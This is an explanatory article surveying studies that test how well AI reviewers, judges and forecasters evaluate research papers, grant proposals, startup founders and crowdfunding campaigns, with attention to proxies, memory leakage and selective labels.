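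Two reviewers can recommend rejection because of different problems, so comparing their verdicts doesn't show whether their reasons match. Kim and colleagues therefore had experts grade each criticism separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, which could also read the supplementary files, inspect any code and search the web.

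The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then decided whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human review of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, of the highest significance and supported by enough evidence.

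| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | Good on all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |
| Worst human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. This may be partly because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit, and a reviewer with only five has good reason to leave out typos. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the AI systems. However, the scientists gave top marks on all three counts 544 times to the best human reviewers' criticisms and 259 times to GPT-5.2's, so an author who wanted as many useful comments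 as possible would have done better with the best human.

The AI reviewers' advantage was also largest on significance, the question the scientists disagreed about most. When a second scientist graded 908 of the criticisms, the two graders gave the same significance rating only 59.9% of the time. They agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who marked nearly everything correct would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness. Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and gives 0.82. The AI criticisms also had a standard layout of claim, quotation and comment, which may have made them easy to recognize.

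Experts' grades can depend on the norms of their field. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses, was that they did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who graded this objection agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at the physics laboratory CERN keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. Knowing that norm helps predict what physicists will object to. But someone who thinks physicists should publish more of their analysis might side with GPT-5.2, and the scientist's grade cannot settle that question. In another 37 comments, the scientists complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when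 the paper contained it, which is a mistake whatever the field's norms are.

### Three AI reviewers are not three opinions

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same thing. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in this way, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans. GPT-5.4 compared the criticisms because there were 65,704 pairs. It was right about 92.7% of a sample of 164 pairs that people had labelled, and the researchers adjusted the percentages for its errors.

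A funder who sees three AI critics make the same complaint therefore has only weak confirmation of it, weaker than if three humans had made it independently. The critics may have found a real problem, or they may have picked up the same habit from similar training data. Running several systems can still be worthwhile, because the tests with planted errors showed that different systems miss different flaws.

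A single AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, about the same as a second human (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together criticized 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the humans criticized, but made only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms.

Figures like these depend on how much each reviewer writes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than an individual human did, but this advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length. Human reviews are also an incomplete answer key, like the lists of known errors in some earlier tests. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had raised, yet the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct.

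### Claude against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Gary King directs the Harvard institute that developed the service. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and often in a hurry, but rapidPeer has experts in the field choose its reviewers and pays those reviewers well to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

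The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 served as the AI judge, a language model that grades another system's critique. It compared each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two the choice depended on the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

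Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. But they had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded clear and useful but not whether it was true.

King and Worthington separately tested whether the reviews' claims were true. They broke the human reviews and the AI reviews written without tools into individual claims, and a model checked each claim against the manuscript. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 checks of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 checks of human claims (15.9%). People checked 90 of the model's rulings and agreed with 87, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

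This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' study, in which the best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the AI systems. But the AI model was newer, the manuscripts came from different fields, and the two studies counted different things as mistakes. King and Worthington's model marked a claim wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. This catches a complaint about a missing robustness check when the paper reports one, but not a demand that specialists would consider misguided. The 45 scientists in Kim and colleagues' study could mark such demands as incorrect.

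Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one with 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another with 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington say that they did not measure whether revisions based on the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing. Their study also leaves out editors' decisions about what to publish. Readers in the study preferred the AI reviews, which misdescribed the manuscripts less often, but an author who followed the advice might still have ended up with a worse paper.

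### Do AI judges favour AI reviews?

An AI judge from a different company may still favor the same qualities in a review as the system it is grading. King and Worthington considered two ways this could distort their results. AI models can favor text written by other AI models, and they may give high scores to fluent but generic reviews.

To test the first possibility, the researchers had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style while keeping the arguments the same. According to 新智元, none of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were of similar length. Claude and GPT models then took turns as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons, and the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging. The researchers checked claims against the manuscripts partly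 because of the worry about generic reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it also received the full manuscript.

Wording and length are therefore unlikely to explain the result. A shared preference for certain kinds of argument is harder to rule out, because the rewritten reviews made the same points as the originals. If a human reviewer spends two pages on one deep objection and Claude lists twelve smaller problems with references, a judge that values coverage will prefer Claude's review whatever its style. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the related objection that a language model generated the criteria the AI judge used to compare the reviews. Erz also reports that almost all the papers were quantitative and that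 the editors may not have been specialists in the subjects they judged.

The editors' choices are the best evidence against this kind of bias, since the editors were human and mostly agreed with GPT-5.5. 新智元 points out that they agreed with the AI judge 87% of the time and with each other only 80% of the time. But the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases, so a judge that always chose the AI review would also have agreed with them 87% of the time. The agreement rate therefore does not show that GPT-5.5 could recognize the cases in which the human review was better.

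Kim and colleagues' results show that an AI judge can agree with experts on individual criticisms about as often as experts agree with each other, and still give a very different picture of how good a critic is. AI judges reached that level of agreement on 908 criticisms that two scientists had graded. The researchers then built a benchmark on 78 papers, with an AI judge as the grader. The judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well evidenced, whereas the scientists had given 60% top marks on all three counts. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini was therefore about 10 points with human graders and 36 points with the AI judge. The benchmark may have used new reviews, which could explain some of the differences between the human and AI ratings.

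### Opinions change

An expert's opinion also depends on when someone asks for it. The safety researchers in TASTE revised their scores after an hour of discussion, although they had no new evidence about the proposals. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 and found that at least 30% of respondents had a higher opinion of their own paper after the review process, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Ratings of research ideas can also change after someone has carried the ideas out. A critic that matched a panel's judgments could therefore fail to match the same people's judgments months later, even if the critic had not become any worse.

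A panel measures what informed people currently think, and for some purposes that is enough. If several specialists read the hospital-robot proposal and say that the dataset contains no tampered readings, the team should take the comment seriously. Their opinion is weaker evidence about whether the project will fail or whether working in simulation would save it. The AI critic learned from the same literature that the specialists read and write. If that literature is too optimistic about how well simulation results carry over to real hospitals, both may confidently recommend switching to simulation. A tester would record this as a match, and nobody would discover the mistake until a hospital tried to use the result.

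## Past projects with known outcomes

A hospital may not try the robot team's result for years, but many older projects have already succeeded or failed, and a backtest uses them to evaluate a critic. The tester picks a past date, gives the critic only what people knew about a project on that date, asks for a judgement, and compares it with what happened next. A funder could take its proposals from 2018, remove everything written since, and find out within a day how well a critic's forecasts matched the results.

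In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) define each case by the evidence available up to a time t₀, a question, and an answer that appears at a later time t₁. They give the critic the evidence and the question, and run it offline with a fixed set of files so that it can't look up the answer. This prevents leakage through search tools, but information about the outcome can also reach the model through its training data or the wording of the case. Leakage through training data is harder to prevent, because a model built in 2026 has probably read a good deal about how projects from 2018 turned out.

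A backtest also needs an answer to score against. Some tests use a direct result, such as which of two methods did better in an experiment, or whether a published finding replicates. Many instead use a proxy, such as citations, acceptances, awards or funding decisions, because these are already on record. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check how many citations a paper has, but the number is only an imperfect sign of how good the idea was.

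### Citations

Citations track how much attention other researchers pay to a paper. They also depend on how many people work in the field, how well known the authors are and where the paper appeared. A paper can also be cited often because it is a convenient example of a mistake.

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models review papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes conference reviews. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, at about 0.15. The models gave average scores of about 7.5 to 9 out of 10, while the human medians were mostly between 3 and 7. The models reported high confidence whether their scores were close to the human ones or far from them. Yet the scores of the best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over the first five years, compared with 0.14 for the human reviewers.

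Both correlations are weak. The model's scores account for about 4% of the variation in citations and the reviewers' for about 2%. The model ranked a paper that reached the top 1% of its field above one outside it 60% of the time, and the reviewers did so 57% of the time.

The sample may also have put the reviewers at a disadvantage. Akella and colleagues describe it as containing hits that reviewers had rated highly, hits they had missed, and ordinary papers they had overrated. It apparently had no ordinary papers that reviewers had correctly marked down, so reviewers would have received no credit for those judgments.

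Memory could explain part of the model's lead, because papers with five years of citations are old enough to be in its training data. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) proposes measuring a paper's impact by how well language models remember it, and reports that this memory correlates with citations even for 2024 papers that had almost none when the models were trained. So even a model that never saw a paper's citation count may rate the paper highly because it was trained on many discussions of it, and in a backtest this looks like foresight.

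The same model looks worse when judged by a different outcome. Akella and colleagues also used a disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Human scores tended to be slightly lower for more disruptive papers (a correlation of −0.09), and this tendency was stronger for gpt-oss-120b (−0.21). A funder might therefore prefer the model for finding steady progress in a busy field but humans for finding work that changes a field's direction.

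Proof of Time uses newer papers, which makes it less likely that a model already remembers the outcomes. In one task, a model sees four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference and has to pick the one with the most citations by November 2025. Citations have only a few months to build up, so the task is closer to predicting early attention than lasting influence. The evidence also gives the models some hindsight, because it includes October 2025 citation counts for papers from 2021 to 2024. Most of the models had a January cutoff, so the counts could show them which topics had become popular since then.

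The eleven models got between 31% and 56% of all the benchmark's tasks right when they could take up to 50 steps with their tools. Ye and colleagues also had an AI judge read 1,759 records of these attempts. It noted luck or guessing in 43% of the correct ones, so a correct forecast was often poor evidence of sound reasoning.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later papers to test an AI judge's ratings of research ideas. A language model proposed 200 ideas, half of them after searching papers from before June 2023. Jiang looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months, and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most successful match. Among the ideas based on a literature search, those the judge rated more novel scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated more feasible scored higher (0.25).

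Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the scoring method would penalize real novelty too. An idea scores above zero only if it closely resembles something other people later published, so an idea nobody pursued scores zero, as though someone had tried it and failed.

### Acceptance and awards

Acceptance records what editors and reviewers thought of a finished paper. It comes sooner than citations, but the NeurIPS experiments showed how much it can depend on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

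In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the standing of the journal that published each paper as the outcome. They reduced articles in eight fields to short pitches containing the research question and the theory, and asked models which of four journal tiers each article had appeared in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, the best small model was right on 59.2% of the pitches after training on 4,479 others. The majority vote of editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6%, excluding ties, and eleven frontier models without this training averaged 31.1%.

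The trained model had clearly learned something about what leading journals publish. But the pitches left out the methods and results, which the journals' editors had seen. A paper with a dull question may have reached a top journal because its data were excellent, and a critic that called the pitch weak would lose points for a reasonable judgement. The model may also have learned which topics top journals tend to publish. Since every article had been published somewhere, the test could not show whether the model would recognize work that no journal would publish.

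Gong and colleagues describe journal tier only as a proxy for quality. They prefer it to citations because it records the decision reviewers face, before anyone knows how much attention the paper will get. This makes it a good label for a tool that predicts editors' choices, but a weaker one for a tool meant to predict whether a project will work.

Awards reflect a small committee's opinion of papers that have already passed review. Proof of Time tested whether models could predict if a paper was in a conference's secondary collection, was in its main programme, or had won one of two grades of award. The best model was right on 33.6% of 122 recent papers, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four outcomes. Ye and colleagues suspect that these outcomes are too noisy for extra evidence to help much.

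Recommendations from individual experts are similar to awards but much more common. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, mixed biomedical papers that at least three experts had recommended on the website H1 Connect with papers from the same journal issues that had no recommendations. After training, the best model told the two groups apart more than 80% of the time. But no model reached 50% accuracy at predicting whether an expert had called a recommended paper good, very good or exceptional, a task where guessing would get a third right. The easier task is flawed, since a paper may have no recommendations simply because none of the site's experts read it.

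### A funder's past decisions

Funders already have past cases in their own files. In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, describes a backtest of its AI system on more than 200 applications from four years. The system uses several AI agents to analyse each application and search the literature, then ranks the applications through head-to-head comparisons. The system was about as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at picking out the applications the lab eventually funded.

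The generalists had an advantage in this comparison because their rankings had helped decide which applications reached the next round and could be funded. The system still matched them. In the current round, it ranked the whole pool for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. This is useful evidence for a funder that is happy with its past choices and wants to make similar ones more cheaply.

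The backtest can't show whether the system would choose better projects, because a critic loses points for favouring any proposal the lab turned down, however good it was. Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist. It suggests that when the AI and the reviewers disagreed, the AI may have spotted something they missed. That is possible, but the lab's past decisions can't show whether it did.

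Other grant backtests use reviewers' scores instead of final decisions. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one of which also funds CRANE. The best model's scores correlated on average at 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores. The correlation with a single reviewer's scores was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. The model was given only the "vision" and "approach" sections, so it might have done better with the full applications.

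The model agreed much less with the members of the funding panels. Its correlation with a single panel member was 0.14, while the correlation between two panel members was 0.38. The model and the panel members both had the difficulty of ranking proposals that were all fairly good, because panel scores exist only for applications that the reviewers had rated highly enough to shortlist. One likely reason the panel members still agreed more with each other is that they had all read the reviewers' scores and comments, which the model had not.

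Matching past scores can also mean repeating past mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* compares models' scores with those that experts gave 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships in 1994. The best correlation was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that women in this group of applicants had needed to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores. The new study removed the applicants' personal details, so a model that judged every application fairly would have disagreed with the experts wherever they had unfairly marked a woman down.

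### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

A proxy doesn't have to be right every time to be useful for comparing critics. Suppose that 80% of useful projects lead to a highly cited paper and that 20% of useless ones do too. If the exceptions have nothing to do with what the critic looks at, then a group of projects in which a share q is useful will produce highly cited papers at a rate of

**0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.2 + 0.6q**

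Groups with more useful projects also have more highly cited papers. If we score critics by citations, one that can tell useful projects from useless ones will therefore still beat one that can't, although it will look less skilled than it is. Its forecasts will also look miscalibrated. If it correctly gives the projects in a group a 10% chance of being useful, 26% of them will have highly cited papers, so the forecast will look much too low.

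Among projects with the same true outcome, the proxy's errors must be unrelated to the critic's scores. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects are useful and two critics each pick 20. The first picks 12 useful projects, and about 11 of its 20 picks become highly cited. The second picks fashionable topics. Only 4 of its picks are useful, which is what random choice would give, but 18 become highly cited because their topics are popular. A backtest scored on citations would rank the second critic well above the first.

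Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, gives a related test of whether a signal is useful for a decision. Someone who updates their beliefs on the signal before acting should do better on average than someone who acts on their prior beliefs alone. Whether a signal passes depends on what the decision is about. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, she examined two signals, whether a result was statistically significant and whether an exact repeat of the study succeeded. Both helped identify effects that were large compared with the noise in the study, but neither helped identify which studies had the direction of the effect right.

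### Hullman's objection and a reply

Hullman argued more broadly in June 2026 that AI reviewers should not use such signals to decide which science is good. She criticizes automated checks for things like reproducibility, robustness to different analyses, and preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data). She does not discuss citations or awards as labels for a backtest, but much of her reasoning applies to them.

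She accepts what she calls integrity filtering. If a paper has invented references, or its own code and data do not produce its reported numbers, something is wrong, although passing these checks does not make a paper good. She objects to "epistemic filtering", in which a tool treats detectable signals as a measure of scientific merit and uses them to rank or reject papers. She finds that developers in AI review research often show only that a model can detect a signal, and assume that the signal indicates good science.

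Her examples show that signals can mislead in both directions. A false effect can replicate repeatedly if every study uses the same flawed measurement, while a real one can fail to replicate because the studies are too small. A preference for preregistered work favours questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploration. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced, so selecting for accuracy would have counted against it.

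Filters also change what researchers do. Once a signal affects who gets published or funded, authors have a reason to shift effort to it from things nobody measures, such as better theory. Hullman doesn't think leaving the final decision to humans solves this, because the flags a tool raises still direct reviewers' attention. If developers can't explain what a signal means for a decision, she sees no reason to expect an ordinary reviewer to know.

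The best reply is that human review is also imperfect. Gong and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. A funder with a thousand proposals has to sort them somehow, and a signal can help even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for good research. Thelwall and colleagues point out that funders should choose better proposals by using scores that tend to agree with experts than by lottery, which some already use for part of their decisions. Gong and colleagues add that a field's record combines thousands of editorial decisions, so it may contain a clearer signal than any one reviewer's opinion.

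This is a good argument for using a tested signal to help with a first rough sort, but it is less convincing for ranking the proposals that remain. Combining many decisions removes errors that differ between reviewers but keeps the ones they share, such as the Swedish reviewers' harsher treatment of women. The reply also does not solve the problem of incentives. Applicants wrote the backtest's proposals before the AI critic existed, so the test cannot show how well the critic will work once applicants tailor their proposals to it.

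Hullman asks developers to state what a signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, and when it is likely to fail, but she does not call for a ban. To meet her request, Stanford Impact Labs would say that its backtest measures agreement with the lab's earlier choices, and that the system could fail by repeating the lab's mistakes.

### Which research idea works better

Checking a prediction against a known result avoids the question of whether a proxy tracks the outcome. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. A model reads descriptions of both methods and predicts which did better on most of the tests in the paper. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for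 finding earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after the cutoff date of GPT-4.1's training data.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed this with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, 869 of them for testing. For each pair, the model predicts which method did better on a particular benchmark. The table shows the percentage of pairs the trained models got right.

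| Test | Pairs | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, full test | 1,585 | 77.0 | GPT-4.1 without training: about 52 |
| Wen and colleagues, language-processing pairs | 45 | 64.4 | Majority of five experts: 48.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6 | None |
| Mule and colleagues, main test | 869 | 77.1 | GPT-5: 61.1 |
| Mule and colleagues, recent work in other fields | 705 | 45.7 | GPT-5: 46.0 |

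Wen and colleagues say that ordinary models did no better than random guessing, but this depends on what counts as guessing. Wen's and Mule's teams both ask about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and mark the pair wrong if the two answers conflict. Mule and colleagues note that a model answering at random would then get only 25%. A model that always preferred the longer description would be consistent and get about 50% if length were unrelated to success. A score of 52% could therefore mean that GPT-4.1 couldn't tell which method was better, or that it gave consistent answers for 80% of the pairs and was right about 65% of those.

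The comparison with experts was small, covering 45 pairs. The trained system was right on 29 (64%) and the experts' majority vote on 22 (49%). Twenty-five researchers, five for each topic, spent about nine minutes on each judgement. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best performer on each topic, the human score rose to 60%, but choosing the best people after seeing their results inflates the score. The experts' poor performance is still informative because most had published on the topic they were judging.

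The test on unpublished ideas is even smaller. The system was right about 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule and colleagues' main result came from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. But their training and test sets covered the same years, so the model did not have to predict later research from earlier research. On papers from 2024 onwards in fields outside language processing, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%. The later date may not be the only cause, because the fields were also new to the model and this test included near ties, which the main test had left out. GPT-5's score also fell, by about 15 points, so the second test was probably harder. But the trained model's score fell by about 31 points, which eliminated its lead over GPT-5.

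Mule and colleagues trained another version of the small model to give reasons for its choices. It did better on Wen and colleagues' pairs, getting 67.5% right without extra training on them, but its reasons often became superficial during training. For example, it would favor an idea as more recent even when the descriptions contained no dates. A funder could get useful predictions from such a critic, but an applicant would often learn nothing from its explanations.

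### Startup founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can pick successful startup founders. Its 9,000 profiles are mostly of people who founded American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the founder's education, earlier jobs, any companies they had previously sold and the new company's industry, but no business plan. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or went public or was acquired at a valuation above $500 million.

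Founders have public careers, so a model might identify one and recall what happened. Chen and colleagues removed names, employers, universities and dates, and replaced exact figures with ranges where the figures were too revealing. Then they asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of them from the original profiles and 15% from the final anonymised versions. DeepSeek-R1, which had no web access, identified 17% and 1.3%. The researchers also dropped founders whom models had identified more than once.

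When the profiles hid only the founder's name, 45.8% of GPT-4o's picks were successes, compared with 29.1% on the final, more heavily anonymised profiles. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the difference came from GPT-4o recognising founders, although the final profiles also contain less useful information. A model that can't name a founder may still have some memory of their career, so testing whether it can name founders probably underestimates leakage.

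Each model said yes or no to each founder. Precision is the share of its picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all the successes that it picked. The main score, F₀.₅, combines them and gives more weight to precision, because investors lose money on bad picks:

**F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)**

The table shows five of the nine models, with an investor who backs everyone added for comparison. All figures are percentages.

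| Critic | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7 | 4.3 | 16.2 |
| o3 | 42.4 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1 | 16.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2 | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| Backing every founder | 9.0 | 100 | 11.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the best precision but the worst F₀.₅, barely above the score for backing every founder. It picked 42 founders, 24 of whom succeeded, and missed the other 786 successes. An investor who makes only a few investments might still prefer it to GPT-4o. A critic that rejected every founder would be right about 91% of them but score zero on F₀.₅, so the metric does not reward blanket pessimism. But yes-or-no answers cannot show whether a critic is well calibrated.

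The success rate in VCBench is 9%, compared with 1.9% among comparable startups in the market. The higher rate makes the results more stable but also raises every model's precision. If GPT-4o accepted the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders in the real market, its precision would fall from 29.1% to about 7.4%. Chen and colleagues put the figure for leading venture capital firms at 5.6%. That comparison is also rough, because those firms choose from the companies they hear about, compete for the best ones, and know much more about them than a founder's résumé contains.

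### Keeping the answer from the model

The most reliable way to stop a model from remembering an outcome is to use cases that finished after its training data end. In *HindSight*, Jiang let the idea-generating model search only papers from before June 2023, but the model's training data ran until December 2023. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin, but the training data could have included papers from the first six months of the period the model was supposed to anticipate.

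Cases newer than a model's training data have had little time to produce results. This doesn't matter for week-long experiments, but for a five-year grant it brings back the delay that a backtest is meant to avoid. Testers could use an old model on old projects, but a funder would learn little about the model it plans to use. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, the same training as GPT-4.1, it reached only 53.7%.

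Search tools need a cutoff as well. Wen and colleagues let their system retrieve only papers from before June 2024. Stanford Impact Labs does not say whether it put a similar limit on the literature searches in its backtest. Without one, a search about a four-year-old application could turn up papers that came out of the funded project.

The wording of a case can reveal the outcome even if the project was not in the model's training data. Someone who knows which idea won may describe it more fully or more warmly. Wen and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions from published papers, with instructions to leave out the results, and used the original papers for older methods so that these would be described fairly. They also had a model propose features that might give away the winner, such as more advanced mathematics, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system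 picked the winner in 81% of pairs where the winner had more of the feature and in 69% of pairs where it did not. The system seems to have used such clues a little, but they cannot explain most of its success.

Testers can also look for signs that a model remembers outcomes by comparing its performance on older and newer cases. Ye and colleagues did this with paper awards. Models that remembered the winners should have done better on the older papers, but seven of the eleven did better on the newer ones. Several scored close to zero on the older papers, far worse than guessing, so something other than memory must have affected the results. The only complete protection against memory is to record the forecast before the outcome exists, as a live test on crowdfunding campaigns did.

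### Projects missing from the record

Removing leakage does not fix selective labels, the missing outcomes of projects that nobody funded, finished or published. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas and 20 of them work. They publish 16 of the successes and only 4 of the failures, so a tester who collects the published ideas will find a success rate of 80%. A critic that gave every idea a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated on all 100 ideas, but its Brier score on the published ones would be 0.52. A critic that gave every idea an 80% chance would get a better score, 0.16, despite being far too optimistic, and a critic that learned from these records would become too optimistic as well.

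Comparing pairs of ideas avoids some of this, because one idea in each pair has to lose. But the losers are usually methods good enough for someone to publish or use as a comparison. The pairs leave out ideas that failed in the first week and were dropped, which are the ones a funder would most like a critic to catch.

In VCBench, every company had raised money or achieved a large exit, so founders who never found an investor are largely absent. The companies labelled as failures had raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million seems to fit the definition of neither success nor failure, and leaving out such cases would make the two groups easier to tell apart. Companies founded in 2018 were not yet eight years old when the benchmark came out in 2025, so some of those labelled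 as failures may yet succeed.

Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas come closest to a complete record. Researchers carried out all 35 and wrote up the results whether or not the idea had worked. The work took an average of 103 hours per idea, or more than 3,600 hours in total, for a test with 33 usable pairs.

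## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Recording a critic's forecast before a project ends ensures that the critic has not learned the outcome from training data or search tools. It also makes the test's designers pick the cases, describe them and define success before they know which choices would make the critic look good, and it keeps them from quietly dropping the forecasts that go wrong.

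Testers have to wait for the outcome before they can check a forecast, so they choose outcomes that arrive within weeks or months. Examples are the amount of money a crowdfunding campaign raises and the result of repeating a published study, which the Center for Open Science's Replicability Challenge uses.

### Thirty live campaigns

Kickstarter is a website where people pledge money to proposed products, and each campaign closes after a few weeks. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 American technology campaigns that launched after every tested model's training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount pledged so far. Nineteen AI models, 346 managers and three investors then predicted which campaigns would raise the most. The researchers put all the forecasts, made between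 October 31 and November 2, 2025, in a public archive before they knew the final totals.

Each model compared every pair of the 30 campaigns in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each campaign appeared in 58 of them, and its number of wins determined its rank. The managers, recruited online, split the same 870 comparisons and judged three each. Their combined answers produced one ranking, so the test cannot show how well any single manager would have done. The investors were current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and banking. They ranked all 30 campaigns from printed summaries, on camera and without software.

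A rank correlation of 1 means that a predicted order matches the real one, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Csaszar and colleagues give the best investor's pair accuracy as about 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better. When the researchers combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67. They only merged finished rankings, though, and an investor who could discuss the campaigns with the model might have added more.

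### What 30 campaigns can show

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck. The researchers repeated the test on 26 other campaigns, without human forecasters. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of 0.54. Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest. All the models are now more than a year old, so the results are better as evidence that AI can do this task well than as a guide to which model to use.

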